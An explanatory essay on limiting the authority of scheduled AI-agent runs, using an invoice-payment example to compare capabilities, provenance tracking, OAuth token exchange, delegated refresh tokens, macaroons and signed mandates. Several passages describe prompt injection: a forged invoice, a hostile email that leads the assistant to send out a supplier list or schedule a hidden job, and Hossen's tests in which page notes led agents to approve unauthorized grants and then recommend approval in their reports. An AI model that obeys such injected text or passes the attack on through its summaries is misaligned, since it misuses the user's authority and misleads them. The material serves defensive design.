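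Most connectors work more like Tymshare's original system. The assistant requests a folder by name, and the service checks whether Ana's account may open it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. If the schedule entry held a capability for the folder instead, some outcomes would change.

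| Change before Friday | The run uses the folder's name | The run holds a capability for the folder |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator puts a new folder in its place | Reads the new folder | Reads the original folder |
| Someone adds a forged invoice to the original folder | Reads the forgery | Reads the forgery |
| Ana loses the right to open the folder | Fails, if the service checks her current rights | Can still read it until someone disables the capability |

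When an administrator replaces the folder, the capability protects Ana from bills in the new one, but the run would also miss genuine invoices that arrive there. Ana would have to find out about the change and choose the new folder herself, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for payments.

A capability may not protect against the colleague's edit. If he had to supply his own capability for every payment he added, he couldn't add the printer. But if the entry already holds a general capability for making payments, he can direct the run to use it by adding a sentence.

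Capabilities also don't always prevent confused deputy attacks when the object stays the same but its contents change. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They count a program as free of these attacks if, for every protected item, the attacker either can't affect its final value or could have written that value directly.

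Capabilities prevent the compiler attack in this language, but they don't protect a program that copies a value from a place the attacker can modify into one he can't, because the program properly holds the capability for the protected place. Even a single true-or-false value can be enough if the program uses it to decide what to write. Ana's run is exposed to both risks because it copies the amount from an invoice and uses the invoice to decide whether to pay.

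Rajani and colleagues show that provenance tracking can do better. The system labels each value with a level of trust no higher than that of any source that influenced it, and blocks a write if the label is lower than the protected item requires. Suppose a payment takes its amount from an outsider's email and its bank account from the accounts office's supplier file. If outsiders rank below the accounts office, the label is

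min(outsider, accounts office) = outsider

A payment would require the level of the accounts office, so the system would block it. It would also block a genuine invoice for the same reason. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer make exceptions by endorsing code that intentionally uses outside input. Ana's company could endorse a step that compares each invoice with a purchase order, but the protection would then depend on how good that comparison was.

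In their language, full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack except in endorsed code. This tracking would be much harder to apply to a language model, because any text in the model's context might have influenced the payment it requests.

A stored capability can also outlive the reason for it. If Ana moves to sales on Wednesday, the capability in her schedule entry may keep working. Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be revoked, contrary to a common claim. Ana could give the job a forwarder, an object that passes its requests on to the folder, and keep the ability to turn it off. Turning it off would cut off the job and anyone else who had received a copy. But someone still has to do that, unless the capability carries its own conditions or the product rechecks her rights each time the job fires.

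### Does a timer break the chain?

Gallo's model ties each use of authority to the request that caused it. It treats a task as a chain of steps s₀, s₁ and so on, where step sᵢ carries a set of privileges Cᵢ. The next step is valid only if

PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) and Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Proof of Relationship (PoR) is evidence that the later step continues the earlier one. The other condition lets a step keep or drop privileges but never add any. Together, the two conditions prevent any step from using a privilege that was missing from the original request. Gallo calls this property Proof-of-Continuity when it holds along the whole chain.

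Suppose Ana's request on Monday covers only reading mail and paying invoices of up to 500 euros. On Friday, a hostile email causes the assistant to try to send the supplier list to an outsider. The mail connector can send messages and its token is valid, but the system refuses because Monday's request didn't include sending mail. The system would still allow payment of the forged 320-euro invoice, because the request covered both reading mail and paying that amount. Checking actions against the original request blocks the use of authority that the task never included, but it doesn't prevent misuse of authority that the task needs.

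Gallo also proves that a system can't combine all three of the following:

- It decides from the privileges a program holds, without considering what caused the request.
- Programs may hold authority of their own alongside the authority that comes with a request.
- No request can cause a program to use authority that the request didn't include.

If the assistant has the right to send mail and the check tests only for that right, both a message Ana asked for and one the hostile email caused will pass. Gallo would keep the last two properties and make every check also depend on what caused the action.

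Under Gallo's model, the chain can continue through a timer, even though nobody makes a request at 09:00 on Friday. The model explicitly allows the next step to begin later, in a program that didn't exist when the previous step ended. Monday's session could leave a record that links to Ana's request and carries its limited privileges. Friday's run could pick up this record and continue the chain, and the timer would only determine when that happened.

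The chain does break if the product starts the run with whatever access Ana's account has that day, because the run's authority then comes from her identity and not from Monday's request. Claude Code's cloud tasks preserve part of the chain, since each task has its own list of connectors and the trigger shows that an authorized session saved the prompt. But the 500-euro limit is only in the prompt, so a check on privileges couldn't enforce it.

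The model would handle the colleague's edit well. His sentence about the printer is a new request, so it should start a new chain with his privileges, which don't include paying suppliers. But the system would have to record who wrote each part of the prompt.

The model fits repeated runs less well because it describes a single line of steps, while fifty Friday runs branch from one Monday request. Branching is left for future work. The model also sets no age limit on a chain, so a run next October would descend from Monday's request as validly as this Friday's. Gallo leaves open whether revocation should stop only future steps or cancel the entire chain.

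An agent that creates its own schedules could also lose track of where a job came from. Suppose a hostile email on Thursday causes the assistant to schedule an extra job for Sunday. If the system records the assistant as the job's originator, Sunday's run starts a new chain with all the assistant's privileges and no link to the email. Gallo acknowledges that a manipulated program could present an action as its own in this way.

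According to Gallo's *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), a system has to check every action and correctly identify its cause to prevent this. Identifying the cause is the difficult part with a language model. Siu and colleagues treat knowing which input led to an action as an ideal that real defences can only approximate. Gallo's proofs concern an abstract model that assumes nobody can forge the links between steps, so they don't establish how well a working product would meet these requirements.

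### Text that comes with a trigger

Claude Code uses a simpler distinction: it separates the task a user saved from the text that arrives when the task starts, and labels that text as untrusted. A program that starts a cloud task and attaches text must present a bearer token made for that task. Anthropic also applies the untrusted label to text that a user adds when starting a run by hand.

A thief who steals the token can start Ana's job and attach instructions, but because of the label, Claude receives them as untrusted data instead of as part of her assignment. The run could still pay invoices at a time the thief chooses. Ana can delete or replace the token with immediate effect.

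The protection is also weaker when a prompt uses the attached text. Suppose the company's purchasing system starts Ana's job and attaches an order number, and her prompt tells Claude to pay that order. Anyone with the token can choose which order the run pays with her authority. She could limit the damage by having the run check that the order is approved and unpaid.

The label has no effect on a job that starts at a set time, because a clock trigger brings no text to label. The forged invoice enters when the run fetches Ana's mail. According to Anthropic's documentation, fetched content "keeps its normal handling", so the invoice meets Claude's usual defences against hostile content but doesn't get the label. The label also doesn't change the run's connectors, so if Claude follows a harmful instruction anyway, it has the same access it would have without the label.

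### Approving access that outlasts the run

A forged invoice might cost the company one payment, but if a run approves an outsider's access to Ana's account, the outsider can keep using the account until someone finds and revokes the grant. Deleting her Friday schedule wouldn't end that access, because the outsider's program has its own grant.

Hossen (2026, *The Agent Clicks Approve*) tested whether text on a web page could lead an agent to misuse authority granted for something else. The agents used an open-source browser framework with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, and the test server treated everything they did as coming from a signed-in user. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a note on the page led to a consent screen for another application. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete some setup work, and the page supplied a webhook address,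 to which a service would keep sending the account's billing events. The user's task didn't mention the application or the address.

| Test | Runs | Unauthorized grants or registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile note, no defence | 73 | 73 |
| Hostile note, with a written policy for the model | 10 | 7 |
| Hostile note, with a check at the service | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless note in its place | 92 | 0 |

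Under the written policy, only the user's task could authorize a grant, and page text was untrusted. Hossen tested it only with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the consent screen. On another version of the pages, which labelled the note as untrusted and used standard consent wording, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded under the same policy. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, but the difference suggests that a defence can look better than it is when test pages contain clues that help the model.

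Before the agent started, Hossen fixed a list of what the user's task allowed, naming either the application and account or the exact webhook address. The service checked the agent's actions against this list. The agents were still misled into attempting the unauthorized action in all 70 runs, but the service refused every time. When the task did name the grant or address, the action went through in all 73 runs.

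The list has to specify which account an application may access. In one test, the task allowed an application to access one account, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong request in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of eight. A list that named only the application would have allowed Haiku's requests.

The result of 73 out of 73 applies only to two short notes on pages that Hossen designed. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in only 4 of 10 runs when a less direct note appeared in small print. The test service also received a correct list. A real service would need a trustworthy way to get one and to recognize that an agent was using the session.

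Hossen didn't test scheduled runs, but the check would suit them well because someone could set the list on Monday. For Ana's job, the list of new grants would be empty, since paying invoices never requires giving another application access to her account. That list is much easier to specify than the payments, whose amounts nobody knows in advance.

The agent's report can still pass the attack on to the user. In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the service blocked, the agent's final answer recommended approving the request. If Ana read such a report, she might approve the request herself. Hossen therefore recommends that products show users the service's decision directly and treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the page.

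## How can a scheduled run be given narrower authority of its own?

Ana's 500-euro limit is written in a prompt that the payment service never receives. The limit is binding only if the payment service, or a program in front of it, checks each request against it.

Ordinary OAuth scopes do little to narrow a scheduled run's authority. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can only grant or refuse a scope, so it can't carry a spending limit or a time of day. In one of the paper's examples, a home system turns on the lights, heating and coffee maker at seven on weekdays. OAuth lets the system keep its access to the coffee maker but has no standard way to limit that access to seven o'clock. In another, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic, and on Tuesday it requests permission to book a park. The consent screen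 lists only the names of permissions, so Alice can't tell that the request is about the picnic. If she calls the picnic off, there is no standard command to withdraw only that task's permissions.

Suppose Ana wants the run to pay only the accounts on Monday's supplier list, at most 500 euros at a time, on Fridays, until 31 December. Several designs could enforce some or all of these conditions.

### An account that belongs to the agent

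Ana's company could create an account for the invoice job and give it only the right to pay listed suppliers up to 500 euros. Friday's run then wouldn't need Ana's refresh token. The product would prove to the authorization server that it runs the invoice agent, and would get a short-lived access token in the agent's own name. This is OAuth's client credentials grant. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an option for agents that act on their own behalf, and advises against using a fixed, long-lived secret as proof. If suppliers sent their invoices to the agent's own mailbox, the run wouldn't need access to Ana's mail either.

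The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, describes a very similar case in which an agent reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and pays small ones automatically. The payment service checks that the caller has the invoice-agent role, that the amount is below a threshold and that the supplier is on an approved list. Larger payments need further approval. If a hostile email led this agent to request 12,000 euros, the service would refuse, whatever the model had concluded from the email.

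The agent's account keeps working after Ana moves to sales or leaves the company, so suppliers still get paid on Friday, which the company may well want. But anyone who can edit the prompt, including Ana, can direct payments they aren't allowed to make themselves. As with AWS's roles, the company would have to control who can give the agent work.

The Coalition for Secure AI addresses this by separating an agent's own rights from those it uses on someone's behalf. Its sample rule allows a payment only if all of these are true:

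- The agent has the invoice role.
- The user is an accounts-payable analyst.
- The amount is at most 5,000.
- The supplier is on the approved list.
- A risk score is below 70.

Under this rule, Ana's move would stop the payments. But the example starts with a user signing in and doesn't cover a run that starts without the user. The guidance also recommends delegation tokens that last seconds to minutes, so Monday's token would have expired long before Friday.

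An agent account also needs someone to look after it. Surapani and colleagues want a company to record an owner, a business purpose and a list of permitted tools before it issues any credentials. They say a change to the agent's prompt or model may be a reason to revoke its access. They also distinguish a suspended agent from a retired one, so a company can stop the account without losing its records.

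### A long task needs a lasting identity

In the OpenID Foundation white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) describes an agent that spends days or weeks onboarding a new employee. It orders equipment from IT, creates a personnel record and enrols the employee in benefits. Tokens tied to a manager's session would expire partway through, so South argues that the agent needs a durable delegated identity, separate from the manager's, that it can use to sign in throughout.

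If the new employee's signing bonus exceeds the company's limit, the agent has to ask someone for approval. South suggests Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard that sends an approval request to a person's own device while the agent continues with other work. Ana's run could use CIBA for an 800-euro invoice. She would see the supplier and amount on her phone and could approve the payment there.

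Kasselman and colleagues add that the agent product has to turn a "yes" given in the product into a grant from the authorization server before the agent proceeds. Ana's stored "always allow" wouldn't meet that standard, because it never leaves the product. They also acknowledge that CIBA doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises mid-operation.

A durable identity is also valuable to an attacker. South warns that if someone takes over the onboarding agent, revoking one token is not enough, and the company has to remove the agent's identity from every connected system.

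The onboarding case is a good argument for an identity that outlasts the user's session, but a weaker one for permissions that last as long. Ana's job runs for only a few minutes a week. Surapani and colleagues favour a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow authority, which suits this job well. The agent would keep the same name in the payment logs all year but could pay only on Friday mornings.

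### A token that names both Ana and the assistant

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular service. In a delegated exchange, the new token names a subject, whose authority it carries, and an actor, who uses that authority. Ana's might contain these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
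| sub | Subject | Ana |
| act | Actor | The assistant |
| aud | Service that may accept the token | The payment service |
| scope | Permissions | Make payments |
| exp | Expiry | One hour after issue |

A payment made with this token can appear in the log as the assistant's work on Ana's behalf. The service can also check both parties' limits and apply the overlap rule, so the run can't pay more than Ana is currently allowed to.

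Services need to agree on where to find the agent's name. The Coalition for Secure AI puts it in the actor field, while Kasselman and colleagues use that field for the OAuth client. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that the original consent request identify the specific agent, but the draft was last revised in August 2025 and has since expired. A newer draft, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), combines user consent with token exchange and defines no new token fields.

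Another IETF draft, listed among the OAuth working group's own documents, would protect the payment after the service accepts it. The payment may pass through several programs inside the service, and those programs would receive a transaction token, a credential tied to this payment and its amount. A thief who found the token in a log couldn't use it to change 320 euros to 3,200. The token doesn't help if a forged invoice has already misled the assistant, because it would then carry the details of the fraudulent payment.

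Token exchange alone isn't enough for Friday's run, because the product needs a valid token of Ana's to exchange and Monday's has expired. RFC 8693 also lets the server return a refresh token, which can be used when the user is absent, but it doesn't specify how tokens obtained with it should preserve the two names and the original limits.

### Asking on Monday to continue on Friday

Zhu and Berg (2026), in *Delegated Refresh Tokens for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules to fill this gap. Both work at the software company Atlassian. Under their draft, Ana's job would go as follows:

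1. On Monday, the product checks the authorization server's published settings to confirm that it supports the draft. OAuth servers ignore parameters they don't recognize, so an older server could miss the special request and return an ordinary refresh token without the new limits.
2. The product presents an access token that carries Ana's identity and is addressed to the product. It proves its own identity, names the payment service, and adds the parameter request_refresh_token=true.
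3. The server decides whether to allow later access. If it does, it records Ana, the assistant, the payment service, the maximum scopes and a final deadline, and returns a refresh token bound to that record. If the response contains no refresh token, the product must treat this as a refusal.
4. On Friday, the product presents the refresh token. The server checks the record and its current policy, then issues an access token for the payment service and a replacement refresh token.
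5. When Ana cancels the job, the product revokes the refresh token and discards its copies.

This works best where one sign-in system issues tokens for both the assistant and the payment service, as a company's own system might. The draft doesn't specify how to carry Ana's authority from one authorization server to another. Her mail and payment services probably use separate servers, so the product would need a refresh token from each.

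#### Why the scopes can only shrink

Let O be the scopes that the server recorded on Monday, P the scopes that its policy currently permits, and R the scopes that the run requests. The scopes G of the new access token must satisfy

G ⊆ O ∩ P ∩ R

O cannot grow, even if Ana is promoted or the run requests more access. This matters because nobody is present on Friday to consent to more, and the request might come from a thief or a misled model.

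The limit is Monday's grant, though, and not whatever the last run received:

| Friday | What policy permits | What the run's token can allow |
|---|---|---|
| First | Read records, make payments | Read records, make payments |
| Second | Read records | Read records |
| Third | Read records, make payments, edit suppliers | Read records, make payments |

The run regains its payment permission on the third Friday because the replacement refresh token keeps its original scopes even when policy narrows an access token. This is convenient if the company suspended Ana's payment rights for a week, but to end the job, the company has to revoke the refresh token.

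#### What the server checks again

At every refresh, the server must check for revocation and reuse, confirm that the request comes from the original client, and apply its current policy. It must also check the relevant state of the user, client, session and workflow. The server can refuse the request even if the refresh token is valid and unexpired. Ana's move on Wednesday can therefore stop the run on Friday, but only if the authorization server is notified of it. A payment service that keeps employees' limits in a separate database might not pass the change on.

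Because this check happens at refresh and not at each payment, the draft requires short-lived access tokens where the server can't cancel them immediately.

Servers that check "session state" would also have to avoid refusing access just because the user has signed out. Ana's session ends when she signs out on Monday evening. If a server refused access for that reason, any scheduled run that started while she was signed out would lack working access.

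#### Revoking one task

The product may use each refresh token and its replacements for only one task. If Ana also has a job that pays the rent, that job gets its own token. Revoking any token from the invoice job cancels all of that job's refresh tokens but does not affect the rent job. Separate tokens also prevent the clash when two jobs present the same refresh token at 09:00.

But the product doesn't send the server a name for the task, so the server can't check that the product uses the token only for invoices. Ana also might not be able to tell the two jobs apart on the payment service's settings page, in which case she would have to rely on the product to revoke the right one. Chen and colleagues want a standard command that withdraws everything connected with the picnic, which would give the user stronger control.

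The draft also expects a task to finish, fail or be cancelled, but a weekly invoice job with no end date may do none of these. Treating each Friday's run as a new task would be hard, because each would need a fresh token for Ana. The product would presumably treat the whole series as one task, which makes the final deadline important.

#### A deadline that use can't extend

The server sets the deadline when it issues the first refresh token, and no replacement can move it. Weekly use therefore can't keep the job's access alive indefinitely. If the deadline comes D days after Monday and the first run is on day 4, the number of Friday runs is at most

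1 + ⌊(D − 4) / 7⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A 90-day deadline allows 13 runs.

The draft lets the server choose D and recommends the shortest practical period. In its worked example, the deadline is eight hours after the start of the first token. That would suit an overnight data job, but it would end Ana's permission on Monday evening. A server operator who expects overnight jobs might not allow 90 days.

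The product may not have the deadline either, because the draft doesn't require the server to report it. Ana might then learn of it only when the fourteenth run fails. A server that also followed Watson's draft on authorization expiry could give the product the date in advance.

None of this limits the amount of a payment. If the payment service's only relevant scope is "make payments", the run can pay anyone, up to Ana's own limit, until the deadline.

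#### Where the draft stands

Zhu and Berg published the fifth revision on 3 August 2026, and it expires on 4 February 2027 unless they replace it. They intend it as a standard and name the OAuth working group in its header, but the IETF lists it as an individual draft, not a working group document. The design has changed a lot since May, when Zhu and Currie (2026) proposed a separate kind of credential for later access. A reviewer then pointed out that RFC 8693 already permits refresh tokens for absent users, and the current version adds rules for those tokens instead. This makes the draft easier to adopt, although providers would still have to build the per-task records and checks.

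### Conditions inside the token

A macaroon is a token that carries a list of conditions, and its holder can add conditions but can't remove them. Birgisson and colleagues introduced the format in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a text. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can recover the key from the code.

Suppose that the payment service has a secret key K. It creates a basic macaroon for Ana, and the product adds her conditions on Monday:

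| Step | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana's invoice job | c₀ = HMAC(K, text 0) |
| 1 | The payee's account is on Monday's supplier list | c₁ = HMAC(c₀, text 1) |
| 2 | The amount is at most 500 euros | c₂ = HMAC(c₁, text 2) |
| 3 | The day is Friday | c₃ = HMAC(c₂, text 3) |
| 4 | The date is no later than 31 December | c₄ = HMAC(c₃, text 4) |

Each code becomes the key for the next. The product gives Friday's run all five texts but only the last code, c₄. When the run requests a payment, the service recalculates the codes from K and compares the last one with c₄. It then checks the payment against each condition.

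If someone deletes the end date, the final code no longer matches. To make a valid macaroon without that date, they would need c₃, which the run never received. The run could still add "the payee is Acme" as another condition, using c₄ as the key, and give the result to a second agent without contacting the payment service.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| 320 euros to a listed account on Friday | Accepted |
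| 320 euros to a fraudster's account | Refused |
| 12,000 euros to a listed account | Refused |
| 320 euros to a listed account on Sunday | Refused |
| Twelve payments of 490 euros to listed accounts on Friday | All accepted |
| 320 euros to a listed account after Ana moves to sales | Accepted, unless the service also checks her current rights |

The twelve payments pass because stopping them would require the service to keep a running total. If the macaroon contains the list of accounts, Ana has to create a new macaroon for every new supplier. If it refers to a list kept elsewhere, anyone who can edit that list can change whom the run may pay.

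The product also has to protect the basic macaroon, c₀, because anyone who has it can leave out all of Ana's conditions. If the product keeps c₀ on its servers to set up other jobs, someone who takes over those servers gets the broader authority.

A macaroon can account for Ana's move by including a condition that requires confirmation from another service, for example that the personnel system still lists Ana in accounts. The run would have to fetch a recent confirmation on Friday and present it with the macaroon. If Ana were no longer listed there, the run couldn't get the confirmation and the payments would stop. The personnel system would need no information about the schedule.

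South compares this approach with token exchange. An exchange needs a call to the authorization server, which adds delay but keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation. A macaroon's holder can narrow it offline, but copies already passed between agents are harder to revoke. For Ana, the delay from one extra call a week hardly matters, so narrowing offline isn't much of an advantage. The main benefit is that the macaroon's conditions can describe her actual job, provided that the payment service can interpret them.

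*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar chain for OAuth. Unlike a plain macaroon, each token is bound to its holder's cryptographic key, which helps protect it against theft. The holder signs a narrower token for the next program.

### Authority that lapses without a renewal

Revocation requires someone to notice that authority should end and to tell the right service, whereas a credential that needs regular renewal stops working if nobody acts. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites Saurabh Deochake's proposal for "heartbeat-bound" credentials in swarms of agents, where a heartbeat is a regular signal that something is still active.

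For Ana's job, the signal should come from a source that stops when the reason for the payments stops. If the product sends it automatically, the credential could remain valid for years after she has forgotten the job.

The company's personnel system could renew the credential every day at 06:00 for another 24 hours, as long as Ana works in accounts. If she moves to sales on Wednesday afternoon, the system won't renew the credential on Thursday, and it will lapse at 06:00 that day. Friday's run then can't pay, even if nobody remembers that it's scheduled.

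This wouldn't detect that Ana has lost interest. To catch that, the product could ask her once a month whether she still wants the job, and renew the credential for 35 days each time she says yes. If she stops answering, the job can run on at most five more Fridays.

Shorter renewal periods stop an unwanted job sooner, but they can also interrupt a job that's still needed. If the personnel system is down on Friday morning, the suppliers don't get paid until it recovers. A monthly question is less likely to cause that kind of interruption, although Ana might miss it during a long holiday.

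A design in which a parent agent sends signals to keep its helpers' credentials valid would need changes to work here. The session that created the schedule ended on Monday, so it can't send a signal on Friday.

### A signed order to pay

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases an agent makes for a user. In the version South described in October 2025, a cryptographically signed Intent Mandate records the user's instruction. When the agent finds something suitable, the user signs a Cart Mandate to approve that particular purchase. If she isn't there but has authorized the task in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate for her, but only if the purchase precisely meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

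For the invoices, Ana would sign her four conditions on Monday. On Friday the agent would create a second mandate for 320 euros to Acme, and anyone who later questioned the payment could compare the two mandates. Together they are much better evidence than a saved prompt. But a signature doesn't make vague instructions precise. If Ana signed only "pay our suppliers' invoices", the agent would still have to decide whether a forged invoice came from a supplier.

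AP2 also suits shopping better than accounts payable. A shop can take part in the protocol and confirm what is in the cart. Ana's suppliers deliver their goods first and then email a bill, so there may be no cart or participating seller. The protocol may also have changed since South described it.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed mandate that can cover more than purchases. The agent's system shows Ana a plain-language version of the mandate, and she signs it with a passkey, a cryptographic sign-in key that usually stays on her phone or computer. The agent has a separate key in secure hardware, registered for one service. When the agent makes a request, the service checks that the agent's signature is valid, that the mandate matches the one on record and hasn't expired, and that it permits the action. Requests that aren't routine also need a new approval from Ana.

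The service also checks a counter that must rise with every request. If it doesn't, someone may have cloned the agent's key, so the service revokes the credential. When the company's sign-in system revokes the agent's access, a signal destroys the agent's keys. All this works only if the machine-readable mandate that the service enforces means the same thing as the plain-language text that Ana reads.

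Neither kind of mandate shows that Ana saw Friday's invoice. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission for a type of action from evidence that a person approved the details of one action, such as booking a particular park for $25. A mandate from Monday gives the run only the permission. That seems acceptable for a payment of 320 euros to a known account, but the service should wait for Ana's approval before a large payment to a new one.

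### What a company could use now

| Design | What it stops on Friday | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Payments above the account's limits | Someone must own the account and control who gives it work | Vendors sell products for it |
| Token exchange | Payments Ana may no longer make, if the service checks her rights | Services must recognize both names | Published standard |
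| Delegated refresh token | Runs after the deadline, access to other services | The provider keeps a record for each task | Individual IETF draft |
| Macaroon | Payments outside the written conditions | The service must understand the conditions | Established format, but few services could check Ana's conditions |
| Renewable credential | Runs after renewals end | An outage can stop a wanted job | Short-lived credentials are common, heartbeats for agents are a proposal |
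| Signed mandate | Payments that don't match the mandate | The service must check it | AP2 is a published protocol, Agent Authenticator a proposal |

Microsoft and Okta are among the vendors with products for managing agent identities, according to South, though different vendors' systems don't work together well. A company can therefore create an agent account more easily than it can use most of the other designs. But a separate account's authority can be only as narrow as the permissions the payment service offers. OAuth already has a standard format for detailed permissions, Rich Authorization Requests, which could include an amount and a payee. This format helps only if the payment service accepts and enforces such requests.

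If the payment service offers no permission narrower than "make payments", the company can put a gateway in front of it, a program that holds the broad credential and checks the supplier, the amount, the day and Ana's current role before it forwards a payment. The run has a credential only for the gateway. South suggests a similar arrangement for older services that accept only a simple key. The Coalition for Secure AI requires such gateways to refuse requests when they can't complete their checks, at least for highly capable agents. The gateway has to be the only route to the payment service, and the company also has to protect the broad credential it holds.

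A cruder option needs no new protocol. The company could have the job pay from a separate bank account and move 2,000 euros into it every Thursday. As long as the account has no overdraft, Friday's run can't spend more than the balance.
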